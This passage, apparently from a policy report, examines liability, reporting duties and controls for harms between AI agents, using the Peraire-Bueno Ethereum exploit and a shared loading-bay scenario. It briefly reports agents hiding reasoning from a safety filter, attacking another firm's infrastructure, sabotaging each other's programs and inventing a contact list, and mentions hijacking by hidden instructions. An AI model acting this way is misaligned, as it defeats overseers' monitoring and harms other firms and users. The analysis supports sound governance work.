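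|---|---|---|
| Contract | The owner sues the rival firm | The firm made a binding promise and broke it, at a cost to the owner |
| Fraud | The owner sues the firm, or prosecutors charge whoever was behind the orders | Somebody knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered |
| Damage to property | The owner sues the firm | The firm deliberately or carelessly damaged the owner's goods or interfered with them |
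| Computer misuse | Prosecutors charge whoever was responsible; in the US the owner can sometimes sue too | Somebody knowingly used or disrupted a computer without permission |
| Product liability | An injured person sues the agent's manufacturer | A defect caused injury or certain kinds of damage |
| Agency | The owner sues the firm for what its representative did | The representative acted with the firm's authority or in the course of its job |

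Contract law gives the owner the simplest claim, if there was a contract. If the shop's terms make an order binding, the rival has broken four hundred promises to pay. If an unpaid order lapses, the owner needs to rely on another term, such as a ban on false names. The agents' lack of intent matters little, because courts judge a promise by how it appears to others. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions.

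Mistakes are harder for existing law to handle. In 2017, after a fault at the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, a trading program owned by a firm called B2C2 sold the currency ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. The result depended partly on whether B2C2 had known that the other side was making a mistake, a test that couldn't be applied to the program itself. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked instead at what the programmer had known, and ruled for B2C2 in 2020. This approach suits a program whose rules somebody wrote, but nobody writes out a language-model agent's plans in advance. A court would probably have to ask what the agent's owner knew about how it tends to behave.

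Fraud law fits the false orders best if the rival's owner asked for them. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud by submitting a false statement to a system designed to respond to it, but that person must be dishonest. If the rival's owner only told the agent to win more business, and didn't know how it was doing so, there may be nobody to convict. American wire fraud law, which covers schemes that use electronic communications, also requires the scheme to aim at the victim's money or property, and the rival arguably took only the shop's customers.

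Property law helps less, since the parts are still on the shelf. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected a trespass claim over mass emails because they hadn't damaged or slowed Intel's computers. Four hundred orders wouldn't slow down most shops' computers either. Negligence, or carelessness, is a promising claim for harm by agents because it doesn't require intent, but courts seldom award damages for it when the loss is purely financial. It works much better when a robot is physically damaged. If one company's careless programming wrecks another's delivery robot, the second company can claim the cost of repairs.

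Computer-misuse laws are hard to apply to false orders because anyone may place an order. Since the US Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren* (2021), a bad motive alone doesn't turn permitted access into the offence of exceeding it. Private claimants also usually need to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. English courts have been more flexible. In 2006, in the case of a teenager who had sent his former employer about five million emails, the High Court held that a firm's general consent to receive email doesn't cover messages meant to disrupt its system. By the same reasoning, a shop that invites orders hasn't agreed to false ones, but prosecutors would still have to show that a person knew what was happening.

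Product liability doesn't depend on what anybody knew. The EU's new directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. But only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work. The company that owns the shop would therefore get nothing, while a patient injured because another agent misdirected a drug cart might succeed. A defect could also be hard to prove, because the manufacturer might argue that the agent was told to win business and did so.

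The law of agency concerns human agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the standard American definition, in which an agent is a person who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under their control. A program can't agree to anything, so it doesn't meet this definition. This matters because employers normally pay for wrongs that employees commit on the job, even if the employer is blameless. If the buying agent were an employee, the rival would probably be liable whatever its owner knew. Because the agent is legally a tool, the shop's owner generally has to find a person at fault.

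Firms can't simply blame the software, though. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and made the airline pay the customer whom the chatbot had misled. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would go further and address agents' lack of intent by holding the people who design and deploy them to objective standards of care.

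### United States v. Peraire-Bueno

The prosecution in *United States v. Peraire-Bueno* failed even though nobody doubted that people had planned the events in the case. The case concerned trading on Ethereum, a public record of cryptocurrency transactions that thousands of computers maintain together. New transactions wait in a public queue until a validator, a computer whose owner has put down a deposit, adds a batch of them, called a block, to the record. Some traders run "sandwich bots", which look for a large purchase in the queue, buy the same token just before it, and sell just after it at the higher price. The original buyer pays more as a result. These trades are controversial but legal.

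A bot that trades this way needs to keep its plan hidden and its trades in the right order. Normally a program called a relay withholds the contents of a block until the validator has signed a commitment to publish it. In April 2023, two brothers who had studied at MIT, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, got round this. BTC-Echo's *Ethereum* and UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026) describe how they did it:

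1. They placed eight bait transactions in the queue. Several bots prepared to buy the same tokens first and sell them straight afterwards.
2. When the brothers' validator was due to add the next block, it signed the commitment with two important fields set to zero, which meant that the block could never be valid. The relay didn't check those fields, so it released the bots' trades.
3. The brothers assembled a block of their own. They kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens, so they sold at the price the bots had just driven up.
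4. The network rejected the faulty block and accepted the brothers' version.

The bots ended up with nearly worthless tokens, and their owners lost about $25 million in roughly 12 seconds. The network fined the validator one ether, then worth about $1,800.

In May 2024, prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. They also brought a charge over stolen property, which they dropped a year later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* calls the victims "cryptocurrency traders" and never mentions a bot. Inner City Press (2025) reports that defence lawyers asked for information about the victims, including whether they were bots.

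At the trial in late 2025, the government presented David Yakira as the human victim. His firm, Savannah Technologies, ran some of the bots. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes his testimony: "You go to bed with $14 million, you wake up with nothing." His bots proposed more than 10,000 transactions a day, but the money belonged to the firm. According to ForkLog, prosecutor Danielle Kudla said in her closing argument that you can't "deceive people" for gain on Ethereum any more than you can by phone.

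The defence argued that the brothers had beaten predatory bots at their own game. Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy* quotes their lawyers as saying it was "like stealing a base in baseball". The lawyers said that Ethereum had no central authority and that nobody had promised the bots anything. The prosecutors replied that the brothers had posed as an "honest validator". The defence called this nonsense, arguing that a validator is code and code can't pose as anything. Coin Center (2025), a cryptocurrency advocacy group, also filed a brief against the prosecutors' theory.

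According to the indictment, the brothers set up shell companies, moved the money through a series of accounts, and searched online for ways to launder it and for the crimes they were later charged with. Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial* lists "how to wash crypto" among the searches. This is good evidence that they expected trouble and didn't think they were only playing a game, but it doesn't show that they lied to anyone.

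After three days of deliberation the jurors couldn't reach a verdict, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial. One juror said afterwards that the jury had agreed on the facts but struggled to apply the law to them.

On 16 November 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers because prosecutors hadn't proved a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence the person who received it. The brothers promised nothing by placing the bait transactions, since joining a public queue doesn't mean agreeing to be sandwiched. The false signature didn't influence the relay, which never checked the relevant fields. The government also hadn't shown that the validator promised a valid block by signing, since the signature might only have committed it to propose the block or pay a penalty. DL News reports that Clarke had asked at an earlier hearing whether that penalty worked like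 a rule, and that a defence lawyer called it only a "disincentive".

The criminal case is almost certainly over. Sidley's *Back Before the Fifth Circuit*, about a different prosecution, explains that the government can appeal against an acquittal where success would restore a jury's guilty verdict, but this jury never reached a guilty verdict. The ruling doesn't declare such trades lawful in general, however. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes Clarke as leaving open whether the brothers' conduct was moral "or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". The bots' owners might also have civil claims that don't depend on fraud.

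Under this reasoning, an owner whose selling agent never checks customers' names may find it hard to argue that a false name influenced it. The shop has a better argument that the orders themselves influenced the agent, because each one led it to reserve a part. Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) reports that Clarke distinguished the case from spoofing, in which traders place orders they mean to cancel. Regulated markets have rules against spoofing, so placing an order there implies that it is genuine. The brothers were not bound by comparable terms on Ethereum. A shop can write such terms itself by requiring every customer to confirm that they intend to pay.

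The brothers planned the scheme over several months, so the case doesn't settle what would happen if an agent had thought of it. Prosecutors could probably recover the agent's notes, but these would prove only what the agent was trying to do. Prosecutors would still need evidence that its owner knew about the scheme.

### When a company has to report

A company might have to report damage between agents even if nobody sues. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

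- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Because of the word "indirectly", the definition covers harm that reaches a person through another agent. It applies if one hospital agent corrupts another's schedule and a patient dies for lack of a drug. It probably doesn't cover the parts shop, which lost sales and not property. The duty to report falls only on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and, once the rules for them apply, on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. A provider has to report once it finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident. When two companies' agents have clashed, each provider may see only part of the evidence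 and conclude that the other's agent was the cause.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a much higher bar. It applies to developers of frontier models, the ones trained with the most computing power, and not to the firms that use them. A "critical safety incident" includes:

- death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model, or after the developer loses control of it
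- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds
- a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Theft by false pretences is among the kinds of conduct that can lead to a catastrophic risk, so the statute could in principle cover a deceitful trading agent. But a trick that cost each shop $600 would have to hit about 1.7 million shops in one incident to reach the $1 billion threshold. The $25 million in the Peraire-Bueno case is a fortieth of that amount.

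The definition leaves out the damage that maths agents at Anthropic did to one another by killing each other's programs. The agents' attempt to hide their reasoning from a safety filter comes closer to meeting it, but the filter didn't exist, and it is doubtful that the episode showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition is close to California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois also passed a law in 2026, and developers there have to check its wording separately to see who must report and how much harm counts.

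Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to look for sources of systemic risk. The code's list of these sources includes a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems, fail to coordinate with them or come into conflict with them. Few official documents come this close to naming harm between agents. But the code treats these tendencies as possible causes of larger dangers. The four risks that every signatory must assess are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. A company that found its agents wrecking a competitor's work would have to act under the code only if it thought this could lead to very large-scale harm.

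### Claims that never reach a court

Every claim in the table needs a defendant, but the shop's owner may have only a list of made-up names. Courts can order a company to reveal who is behind an account, but the owner must first know which company to ask. Chocron and colleagues point to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained it, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its own tests. The attack was traced to OpenAI only when the two investigations were connected.

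Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can solve single cases with existing methods, but they expect the number of cases to be the problem, since each investigation needs records and permissions from several organisations. They compare this with reports of software flaws, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and overwhelmed the US agency that processes them, even though it processed more than ever. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody knows how many harmful incidents agents will cause. Better ways to identify agents would help with part of this, but finding the account behind an agent doesn't always settle who is liable. If a third party hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, its owner is a victim too.

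Small losses often go unclaimed even when the defendant is known. If the same trick cost 100,000 shops £600 each, few owners would pay a lawyer to recover the money. Group claims and public enforcement can deal with this, provided somebody notices that the losses have a common cause.

Fault can also be spread over several firms. One company trains the model, a second builds the buying agent on top of it, the rival gives it a goal, and a marketplace allows unpaid reservations. Each can say that it acted reasonably and that the others caused the harm. If two or more of them were careless, courts know how to divide the damages. The case is harder when nobody was careless, as when two delivery robots that follow sensible but incompatible rules collide in a doorway.

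Finally, a court can't stop a loss that takes 12 seconds. An injunction is useful against a rival who sends false orders every morning, but Yakira's firm lost its money while he slept. Compensation can still come later if the defendant has money and hasn't hidden it, but it can't repair damage such as a missed dose of medicine.

### Whether general law is enough

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think that existing law and software engineering can cope if developers keep improving how they train agents. They argue that agency law is useful as a list of harms to avoid, but that lawmakers shouldn't apply rules for human agents directly to software. An AI agent generally has to act through APIs, the fixed channels programs use to send each other requests, so whoever runs the receiving program can decide what it will accept. If the shop's system refuses to reserve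 a part before payment, the false orders fail without a court having to determine anyone's intent.

This is a good answer for the parts shop, whose owner would need to do little more than change the ordering software. It is a less complete answer to harm between agents in general. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents in the duty of loyalty that human agents owe their principals. Loyalty protects an agent's user, but a perfectly loyal buying agent might still place false orders. APIs also don't help much when the damage comes from permitted requests that are each harmless on their own, or when two robots meet on a pavement.

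Kolt is more doubtful that familiar remedies will work. He argues that the incentives, monitoring and penalties people use to control human agents may fail with software that makes decisions nobody can interpret and acts at great speed and scale. He wants new legal and technical infrastructure, including ways to see what agents are doing and to hold someone liable for it.

The acquittal of the Peraire-Buenos doesn't settle this disagreement. Steptoe takes it as a sign of how quickly technology can outpace the law, and suggests the same tension will arise with autonomous agents. But the traders had chosen a market with no terms of use, and their bots were trying to profit at other people's expense. A court that refuses to call the result fraud may just be declining to write rules for a market that had operated without them, which isn't necessarily a gap in the law.

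New offences or special liability rules for harm between agents therefore look premature. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure, but nobody has yet documented a case in which one firm's language-model agent damaged another firm's agent and cost that firm money. Legislators would have to guess which claims would fail in court. Finding an agent's owner is a different problem because it doesn't depend on how judges treat intent or carelessness. If the shop couldn't find the owner, its claim would fail even if the law favoured it on every other point.

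## Choosing measures and who should take them

The best measures depend a lot on who controls the agents. A company that runs all the agents in an incident can usually find out which of them did the damage and switch it off, but it may be able to do neither if one of the agents belongs to a stranger.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use this idea to sort agents into three levels. They wrote the report at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for the Australian government. Their 2025 report dealt with agents inside a single organisation and advised testing them together in stages, from a small simulation to something close to real use. The new one also covers agents that meet other people's agents:

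- One organisation controls every agent, as when a company's coding agents share a private codebase.
- Several organisations control their own agents but accept common rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace.
- Agents meet in an open environment, such as the public web, where nobody sets rules for all of them.

A system's level depends on the weakest set of rules that any two of its agents share, and a company's system can change levels without the company noticing. Suppose a shop builds an agent to help human customers. When a customer sends her own assistant to ask for a refund, the shop's agent is dealing with software that the shop neither chose nor tested.

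### One organisation

Agents that share an owner mostly fail by misunderstanding each other or spreading each other's mistakes. In mid-2025, four agents in AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for the list, although people kept telling them that it did not exist.

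The owner can do a lot about this. It can make agents pass on information in a fixed form instead of free text. An agent booking travel that receives only "flight to Sydney, two nights" may guess the departure city, but an empty box for the departure airport gives it a reason to ask. The owner can also label the files that somebody has checked, keep backups, and make sure that shutting down an agent also shuts down any helpers it started.

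Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, marketplaces and other firms, and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Many clashes at this level will therefore probably come from agents that happen to share a calendar, a codebase or, as with Anthropic's maths agents, a folder.

Once a second firm joins, the owner loses much of this power. It can't read the other firm's instructions to its agent, switch that agent off or restore the agent's files. It also can't undo a deal by itself if the other firm has already shipped the goods.

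### Several organisations under agreed rules

Agents from different organisations can misunderstand each other even when they use the same form. For example, one might take "deadline" to mean the day goods are sent, and the other the day they arrive. The agents may also have opposed interests, so they can bluff, use up a shared resource or settle on a high price together.

Some controls at this level belong in a contract, where the organisations can define their terms, say how they will settle disputes, and require everyone to take part in tests. Other controls belong in the shared system, which can reject incomplete messages or delay a purchase until both sides have had time to object.

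A cooling-off period would help in a case that Reid and colleagues describe. A company authorises its buying agent to spend $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. But the agent checked its limit only once, when negotiations began several days earlier, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. The company could cancel the deal during the cooling-off period.

Asking each firm to restrain its own agent works poorly when the agents share a scarce resource, because a firm that holds back loses out to the others. Whoever runs the shared system has to enforce a limit on every firm.

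These rules bind only those who have accepted them. An open environment may have no operator to ban cheaters, no shared log, and no way to test agents together, because nobody knows in advance which agents will take part.

### An open environment

Strangers' agents may be hostile, and one owner can pose as many owners, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, the social network for agents, that found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. That is an average of nearly 90 agents per person, so a count of agents is a poor measure of how many people agree on something. The ratio doesn't prove that anyone was cheating.

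Agents can also harm others they never interact with. If an agent adds a faulty tool to a public directory, the tool may affect every agent that uses it.

An organisation has two sensible options. It can give its agent a narrow job and few permissions, and have it treat everything it reads as untrusted. Or it can let the agent do more, but only with other agents that follow the same voluntary standards for proving their identity. These standards exist, but Reid and colleagues find that most of the services needed to make them useful are missing. For now, most organisations should probably choose the narrow job, even though it makes the agent less useful.

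### What the main measures do

Each of the main measures prevents some kinds of harm and leaves others:

| Measure | Harm it helps prevent | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers tied to an owner | False orders under made-up names | Damage by a hijacked agent with a genuine identifier |
| Shared logs | Repeat losses from a cause that nobody could trace | The first loss |
| Limits on rate and permissions | Flooded queues and deleted files | Lies told through permitted messages |
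| Rules for stopping and calling a person | Long fights between agents | Damage done before the alarm |
| Reputation records | Repeated cheating by a known agent | A betrayal by an agent with a good record |
| Group testing before release | Clashes that appear only when agents meet | Clashes with agents that weren't in the test |
| Insurance | Financial ruin after a large loss | The damage itself, and losses outside the policy |

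Limits are usually the best first measure because they are cheap and a system's operator can impose them alone. The parts shop could let each customer hold at most five unpaid reservations, though honest bulk buyers would then have to pay sooner or ask for an exception. A rival could still place 400 false orders by opening 80 accounts, so the limit works much better if the shop knows which accounts belong to the same owner.

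An agent could carry an identifier tied to its owner. An issuer checks who the owner is and gives the agent a credential, with a secret key that the agent uses to sign its orders. A shop that receives an order can check the signature without seeing the key. Somebody has to pay for the checks on owners, and the issuer has to be able to cancel a credential and tell everyone who might rely on it. Credentials that expire quickly make cancellation less of a problem, but they work poorly for an agent that runs for months.

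The systems that manage staff accounts inside a company can already do most of this. Payment networks have started too. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. The open web has no widely trusted issuer. Reid and colleagues compare this gap with the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing security certificates automatically and for free.

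Shared logs help when each firm has recorded only its own side of an incident. Each firm signs its records so that it can't quietly change them later, and a common set of identifiers lets an investigator match the two sides. A signature proves that the firm committed itself to that version, not that the record is true. If the buyer's log shows ten orders and the seller's shows four hundred, the investigator knows to examine that discrepancy. The main drawbacks are the storage required and the risk of revealing prices or customers' details to a competitor.

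Rules for stopping conflicts between agents can be simple. A system could freeze any item that two agents have changed back and forth three times in a day, then phone a named person. This would have caught the two Wikipedia bots that kept undoing each other's edits to references. The agents should call a person even if they could settle the matter themselves, because an agreement between them can sacrifice what a user asked for.

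A person has to review the alerts, however, and someone who gets 300 a day will soon approve them without reading them. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and planting known errors to see how many the reviewer catches. A hostile agent might also trigger an alert on purpose to freeze a rival's booking, so the operator should be able to lift a freeze quickly.

Group testing takes many repeated runs and a lot of computing time. Testers should include failures such as a late reply, a corrupted message or a missing agent. If rival firms are involved, each has to let its agent into a shared test, which may reveal how the agent negotiates. A firm can test against copies of its own agent instead, but a rival's agent may behave quite differently. Test results also go out of date, because a booking agent that passed alongside a handful of others may be competing with dozens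 six months later.

### Insurance against other people's agents

Insurance spreads a loss that would be too large for one firm. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing £50,000 because of another firm's agent. The insurer expects ten claims, or £500,000, so each firm pays £500 plus the insurer's costs and profit. If the losses are independent, there will almost never be more than 20 claims in a year, so a reserve of £1 million is nearly always enough.

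If all the firms use the same model and an attacker finds a flaw in it, they could all claim at once, for £50 million. An insurer that worried about this would charge much more, cap its payments or exclude such attacks. It would also have trouble estimating the 1%, because so few cases have been recorded.

Firms need to check what kind of policy they are buying. Liability cover pays when the policyholder owes somebody else money, so the parts shop would need a different kind of policy to recover its own lost sales. The customers who waited for a part would probably get nothing under either policy.

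Insurers can still reduce harm by asking for precautions. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from a company that works with insurers, requires firms to log what their agents do. A firm that wants cheaper cover then has a reason to keep logs even if no law requires them.

### Privacy and second chances for cheats

An identifier that helps a shop find a cheat also makes it easier to track everyone else. If a woman's AI assistant used the same identifier to book a clinic appointment, write to a divorce lawyer and apply for jobs, anyone who combined the three sites' records could learn a lot about her.

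The issuer of agents' identifiers could give an agent a different one for each site and reveal the connection only under a court order. But the issuer's list linking these identifiers would attract thieves, and an agent banned from one site for cheating would look new at the next. Some cryptographic methods let an agent prove one fact without revealing others, such as that its owner has enough money but not how much. Someone would still have to decide which facts a site may ask for.

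In the tracing method of Chocron and colleagues, a model company searches its logs for a planted text. This intrudes less on privacy, because nobody has to register an agent in advance and investigators don't see unrelated conversations. But the method is hard to use once the agent has left, since someone first has to get the text to the agent.

A reasonable compromise is to require an agent to identify its owner only when it does something that can cost others money, such as reserving stock. An assistant that only compares prices could stay anonymous, with a limit on how often it can request them.

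Reputation records have the opposite problem, because people who cheat want to be forgotten. Suppose a selling agent can gain £500 for its owner by taking a payment and sending nothing. A new account with enough small, honest sales to look respectable costs £22. The marketplace has an 80% chance of catching the fraud, in which case it closes the account and keeps a deposit of D pounds, but can't recover the £500. Cheating pays if

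500 > 0.8 × (22 + D).

With no deposit, the owner faces an expected loss of £17.60 for a gain of £500. The deposit would have to be above £603 to make cheating unprofitable on average. A deposit that large would also keep out many honest newcomers, so a marketplace may prefer to limit new sellers to small orders, which reduces what they can gain from one fraud.

Cheats can also invent praise, for example by having ten accounts recommend an eleventh. If the marketplace knows that one person owns them all, it can ignore the recommendations. Even honest reviews can mislead when a language model summarises them. Reid and colleagues report that such summaries tend to give praise too much weight, and they know of no working reputation system for agents that deals with both this bias and fake praise.

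### Three firms and one loading bay

Suppose three delivery firms share the loading bay of a shopping centre. The centre's booking system has 12 slots before 10 a.m., and each firm has told its agent to get five, so the agents are trying to book 15 in total. The centre set up the system for human schedulers, who sometimes swapped slots by phone, and any user can cancel any booking. One morning an agent finds the bay full and cancels two of a competitor's bookings. The competitor's agent does the same to the third firm. Within an hour the agents have made hundreds of cancellations, and a van with medicines for the centre's pharmacy is stuck outside.

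Had all three agents belonged to one firm, it could simply have told them which vans mattered most. Here the firms are rivals, and a firm that pauses its agent first may lose all its slots to the other two. The centre is the only party that can stop everyone at once, so the order of steps matters:

1. The firm that notices the problem stops its agent from cancelling other firms' bookings, saves the agent's records and phones the centre.
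2. The centre freezes all bookings and cancellations. It restores the schedule from before the first hostile cancellation, and a member of staff directs the vans that morning, starting with the medicines.
3. The other two firms also save their records and withdraw their agents' permission to cancel for others. All three warn customers whose deliveries will be late, and check whether anyone told an agent to behave like this.
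4. Before it lets the agents back in, the centre changes the system so that each firm can cancel only its own bookings and hold at most four early slots. Swaps need both firms' consent. The centre ties each account to a firm, keeps a log that all three can check, and tests the new rules with copies of the three agents.
5. The firms report the incident to the developer of the model behind their agents. The developer tries to reproduce it, looks for similar reports from other customers, and trains the model to tell its user when it can't get five slots fairly.
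6. A regulator checks whether the delayed medicines harmed anyone and whether a statutory reporting duty applies. If not, one bad morning at one loading bay needs no further action.

The new rules end the cancellations but not the shortage, because there are still 15 vans for 12 slots. The centre could open the bay earlier or charge more for popular times. If it had banned hostile cancellations but set no cap, the agents would probably have raced to book all 12 slots as soon as they became available.

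The developer comes fairly late in this order because it couldn't have known about the loading bay's permissions. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can't predict every way people will use their models. They would keep checks on models and add other kinds of governance, including governance of how people delegate to agents and how agents interact. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in sharing the responsibility, but the loading bay case supports their point. A better-behaved model would have helped, but a hostile or badly instructed one could still have cancelled every booking.

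The regulator would have more to do if the same booking software ran in 300 shopping centres. It could ask the supplier to block users by default from cancelling each other's bookings, which would protect all 300. It should also step in if a centre ignores the problem because the losses fall on people who aren't its customers, such as the pharmacy's patients.

### What official bodies have done

Official work on agents in 2026 was mostly research, consultation and advice. In February, the US standards institute NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols for agents, and research on their security and identity. That month, its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a possible project about how to identify agents and control what they may do, mainly inside organisations. The project could eventually help establish common identifiers, but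 a request for comments doesn't oblige anyone to use them.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January. The voluntary framework asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before they deploy it, keep people accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. Reid and colleagues draw on it for several measures that would help with harms between agents, such as giving agents their own place in a company's account system and labelling data with its origin so that investigators can trace a malicious instruction.

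Australia has gone furthest in directly addressing interactions between agents. On 10 August, its Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a web page alongside the Gradient report. The page, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), explains the three levels for businesses and policymakers. The department paid for the report, but the report makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to anything.

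*When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) turns the findings into advice from Australia's National AI Centre. It advises organisations to test their agents together and to assume that an anonymous agent might attack. Before agents from different organisations interact, it says, the organisations should agree on safeguards and on when to involve a person. Solomon also promises further guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have published separate security advice on adopting agents.

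None of these documents creates a legal duty, although a firm that ignores them must still keep its contracts, protect personal data and make any reports that a statute requires. Advice can become binding if somebody with enough power adopts it. The shopping centre could require logs and test results from anyone using its bay, and a government department could require them from its suppliers. A court might also treat widely accepted guidance as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

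Regulators who want quick results should look at contracts and purchasing rules before they ask for a new law. This works less well in open environments, where there is often no contract. Public money is better spent there on a common issuer of identifiers, because every firm would benefit but no single firm has much reason to pay for it. Reid and colleagues think a government-funded standards body may be best placed to set one up, and say that none has done so.

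### Evidence that the measures work

Very little evidence shows that any of these measures reduces harm between agents in ordinary use. Reid and colleagues say their controls could work in principle, and leave each organisation to decide which are worth the cost. Much of the research behind the controls shows that a problem exists but not that the remedy works. One study they cite found that about a third of failures in groups of agents came from poor coordination. Fixed message forms might prevent many of these failures, but we can't tell from the study how many.

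The best evidence from real use concerns much simpler programs. Wikipedia's bots apparently stopped clashing over links between languages once those links were stored in a central database. In the 2010 flash crash, prices steadied after an automatic five-second pause in trading. Both cases are encouraging, but we can't be sure what would have happened without these measures, and neither involved agents that could look for a way around the rule.

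Tests with language models have been more useful for showing what doesn't work. In one test that Reid and colleagues cite, models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting-summary tasks, despite instructions to protect it. This is a good reason to keep such information away from the agent instead of relying on instructions. Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee that agents will avoid making the same mistake either, since the agents that searched for the imaginary contact list came from several companies.

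Better evidence needn't be expensive. A company that runs booking systems for 40 loading bays could introduce the new cancellation rules at 20 of them, chosen at random, and compare those bays with the other 20 after three months. If it changed all 40 at once, it couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the rules or from a new version of the agents. It should count late deliveries as well as cancellations, because a rule against cancelling other firms' bookings will reduce cancellations even if just as many vans wait outside.
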